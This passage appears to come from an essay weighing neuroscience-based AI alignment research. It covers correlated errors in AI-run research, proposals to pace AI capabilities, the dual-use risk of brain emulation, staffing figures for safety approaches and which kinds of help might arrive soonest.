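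Even correct studies can mislead people about the total risk if they share assumptions. Suppose five studies conclude that a reward function is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If they all rely on the same mistaken idea about what a circuit does, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Thousands of AI researchers running on the same weights would be especially likely to share such a mistake.

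In most sciences, researchers eventually correct mistakes through further experiments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says this works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. In alignment, researchers might not discover a mistake until they have deployed a dangerous AI.

Much of this applies to any alignment research that AI does, so it doesn't count against studying brains in particular. Neuroscience even has one advantage, because researchers can safely test a claim about a circuit in a mouse's brain by switching the circuit on and off. But that tests only the claim about the mouse. AI is likely to greatly speed up the mapping of brains, but to help much less with using those maps to make AI safe.

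### Buying more time

Another way to raise q is to delay the AI. Chan and Huamani report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as saying it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown or pause, partly to let alignment research keep up.

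Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested a way to organise this. Companies would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He is open to shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss also doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning, so companies could keep making their agents more capable without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

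In the example, q rises from 0.35 to 0.42 if the AI is delayed by two years, and to 0.59 if it is delayed by five. A short pause would therefore help a slow brain project less than halving the project's length would. Pachocki's milestones would also favour research on inspecting AI models, because a company couldn't move on until that research had succeeded. Brain research would gain some time, but a company wouldn't have to wait for it to succeed.

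### Research that makes AI more dangerous

So far the harm H has played no part, but brain research could help people build dangerous AI. Critics of whole-brain emulation, which means running a complete human mind on a computer, make this argument:

1. Nobody can emulate a whole brain without first learning to emulate parts of it.
2. AI developers could use some of those parts to build more capable AI.
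3. It takes much less knowledge to make an AI capable than to make it behave like a human being in every situation.
4. So research towards emulation adds to the danger until it almost completely succeeds, and most projects would stop before that.

Researchers might hope to skip the dangerous intermediate stage by using machine learning to fill in whatever they can't measure. Critics reply that this would make the emulation less human. Suppose a team copies the brain's fast activity accurately but doesn't know how its neurons change over hours and days, so it trains a substitute for that process. The result might behave like a particular person for 30 seconds and then gradually stop resembling them. It could still be very capable, because it's easier to find a learning rule that works than to find the one people have.

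Another possible answer is that one well-funded project could keep all its work secret until it had a complete emulation. But it would need many specialists for many years, and something would very likely leak.

The argument's second premise is its weakest. AI developers have made rapid progress with transformers and may have little use for partial knowledge of how the brain works. The danger of brain research therefore depends a lot on whether Byrnes is right about LLMs. If LLMs are enough for superintelligence, knowledge of the brain's learning algorithm adds little danger, and there may be no system that could use a brain-like reward function, whereas a plateau in LLMs would make that knowledge much more dangerous and the reward function much more useful. So people who rely on a plateau to defend brain research should also take its risk more seriously.

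The brain's drives and its learning algorithm are partly separate subjects, which helps. Finding out how the hypothalamus responds to a friend's face would not reveal how the cortex learns physics. Some critics of emulation accept that connectomics could be an exception, as long as researchers don't use it to work out the learning algorithm.

The five-brain programme wouldn't keep the two apart, though, because it would map whole brains, including the cortex, and publish everything. Marblestone and Payne also promote the maps as templates for more efficient computer chips and as training material for engineers of brain-inspired AI. A more cautious version could map the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex. That would lose some of the medical value and might miss connections that explain how a learned thought triggers an innate drive.

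The 2024 roadmap's preference for work that adds more to safety than to capability is sensible. But researchers have to guess at both before they have results, and anyone who wants to fund a project has a reason to guess in its favour. Robust vision and better memory would make an AI more useful, while a test that detects deception mainly makes it safer. Projects that produce tests and monitors are therefore easier to justify under this policy than projects that produce designs.

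### How many people work on this

The 2025 edition of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, estimates how many people work on each approach, counted as full-time equivalents:

| Approach | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Improving current models through further training | More than 500 |
| Sparse coding, a form of interpretability | 50–100 |
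| Detecting lies and deception | 10–50 |
| Brain-like AGI safety, including Byrnes's work | 1–5 |
| Human inductive biases | 4 |

The last two rows add up to at most nine people, fewer than one for every 50 who work on improving current models. The entry for inductive biases covers attempts to learn from how people acquire trust and honesty. Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases* lists its outputs, which include the *Nature* paper that trained vision models on people's odd-one-out choices.

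These figures are rough, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The two rows also leave out most neuroscientists whose work might help, and most people who study raters. Still, the gap is so large that better counting would probably not close it.

One more person can add more to a small field than to a large one. Suppose the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it. Going from 5 people to 6 then adds ln(6/5), or about 0.18, while going from 500 to 501 adds about 0.002. If the fields were otherwise equally promising, the extra person would add about 90 times as much value in the small one, which would make up for a much lower chance of finishing in time.

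But the fields may not be equally promising. A field can be small because hardly anyone has looked at it or because people looked and left, and there is some evidence of both here. Few people have tried to write a reward function based on social instincts, while AE Studio left brain-computer interfaces because it expected them to take too long. The staffing figures are a good reason to move from five people to 20, but they are little help in deciding whether to spend $150 million.

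### Which kinds of help would come soonest

Methods for examining AI models would arrive soonest, because some are already in use. A researcher can borrow a localizer from brain imaging and try it on an existing LLM the same week. But the most useful methods may have been borrowed already, so there may not be many left.

Research on supervisors is almost as fast, since a developer can change its instructions to raters in a day, but this research hasn't yet produced a remedy that works at scale. There may also be little time left to improve individual ratings if AI replaces human raters.

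Teams can already fine-tune small AI models on existing brain recordings, but the larger benefits of training on brain data depend on recordings that don't yet exist and could take years to collect.

Copying a brain design would take longest. The mapping alone takes five years in the five-brain programme. Someone who expects superintelligence around 2030 should spend very little on it beyond small experiments that use what neuroscientists already know. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s has a much better reason to pay for the maps.
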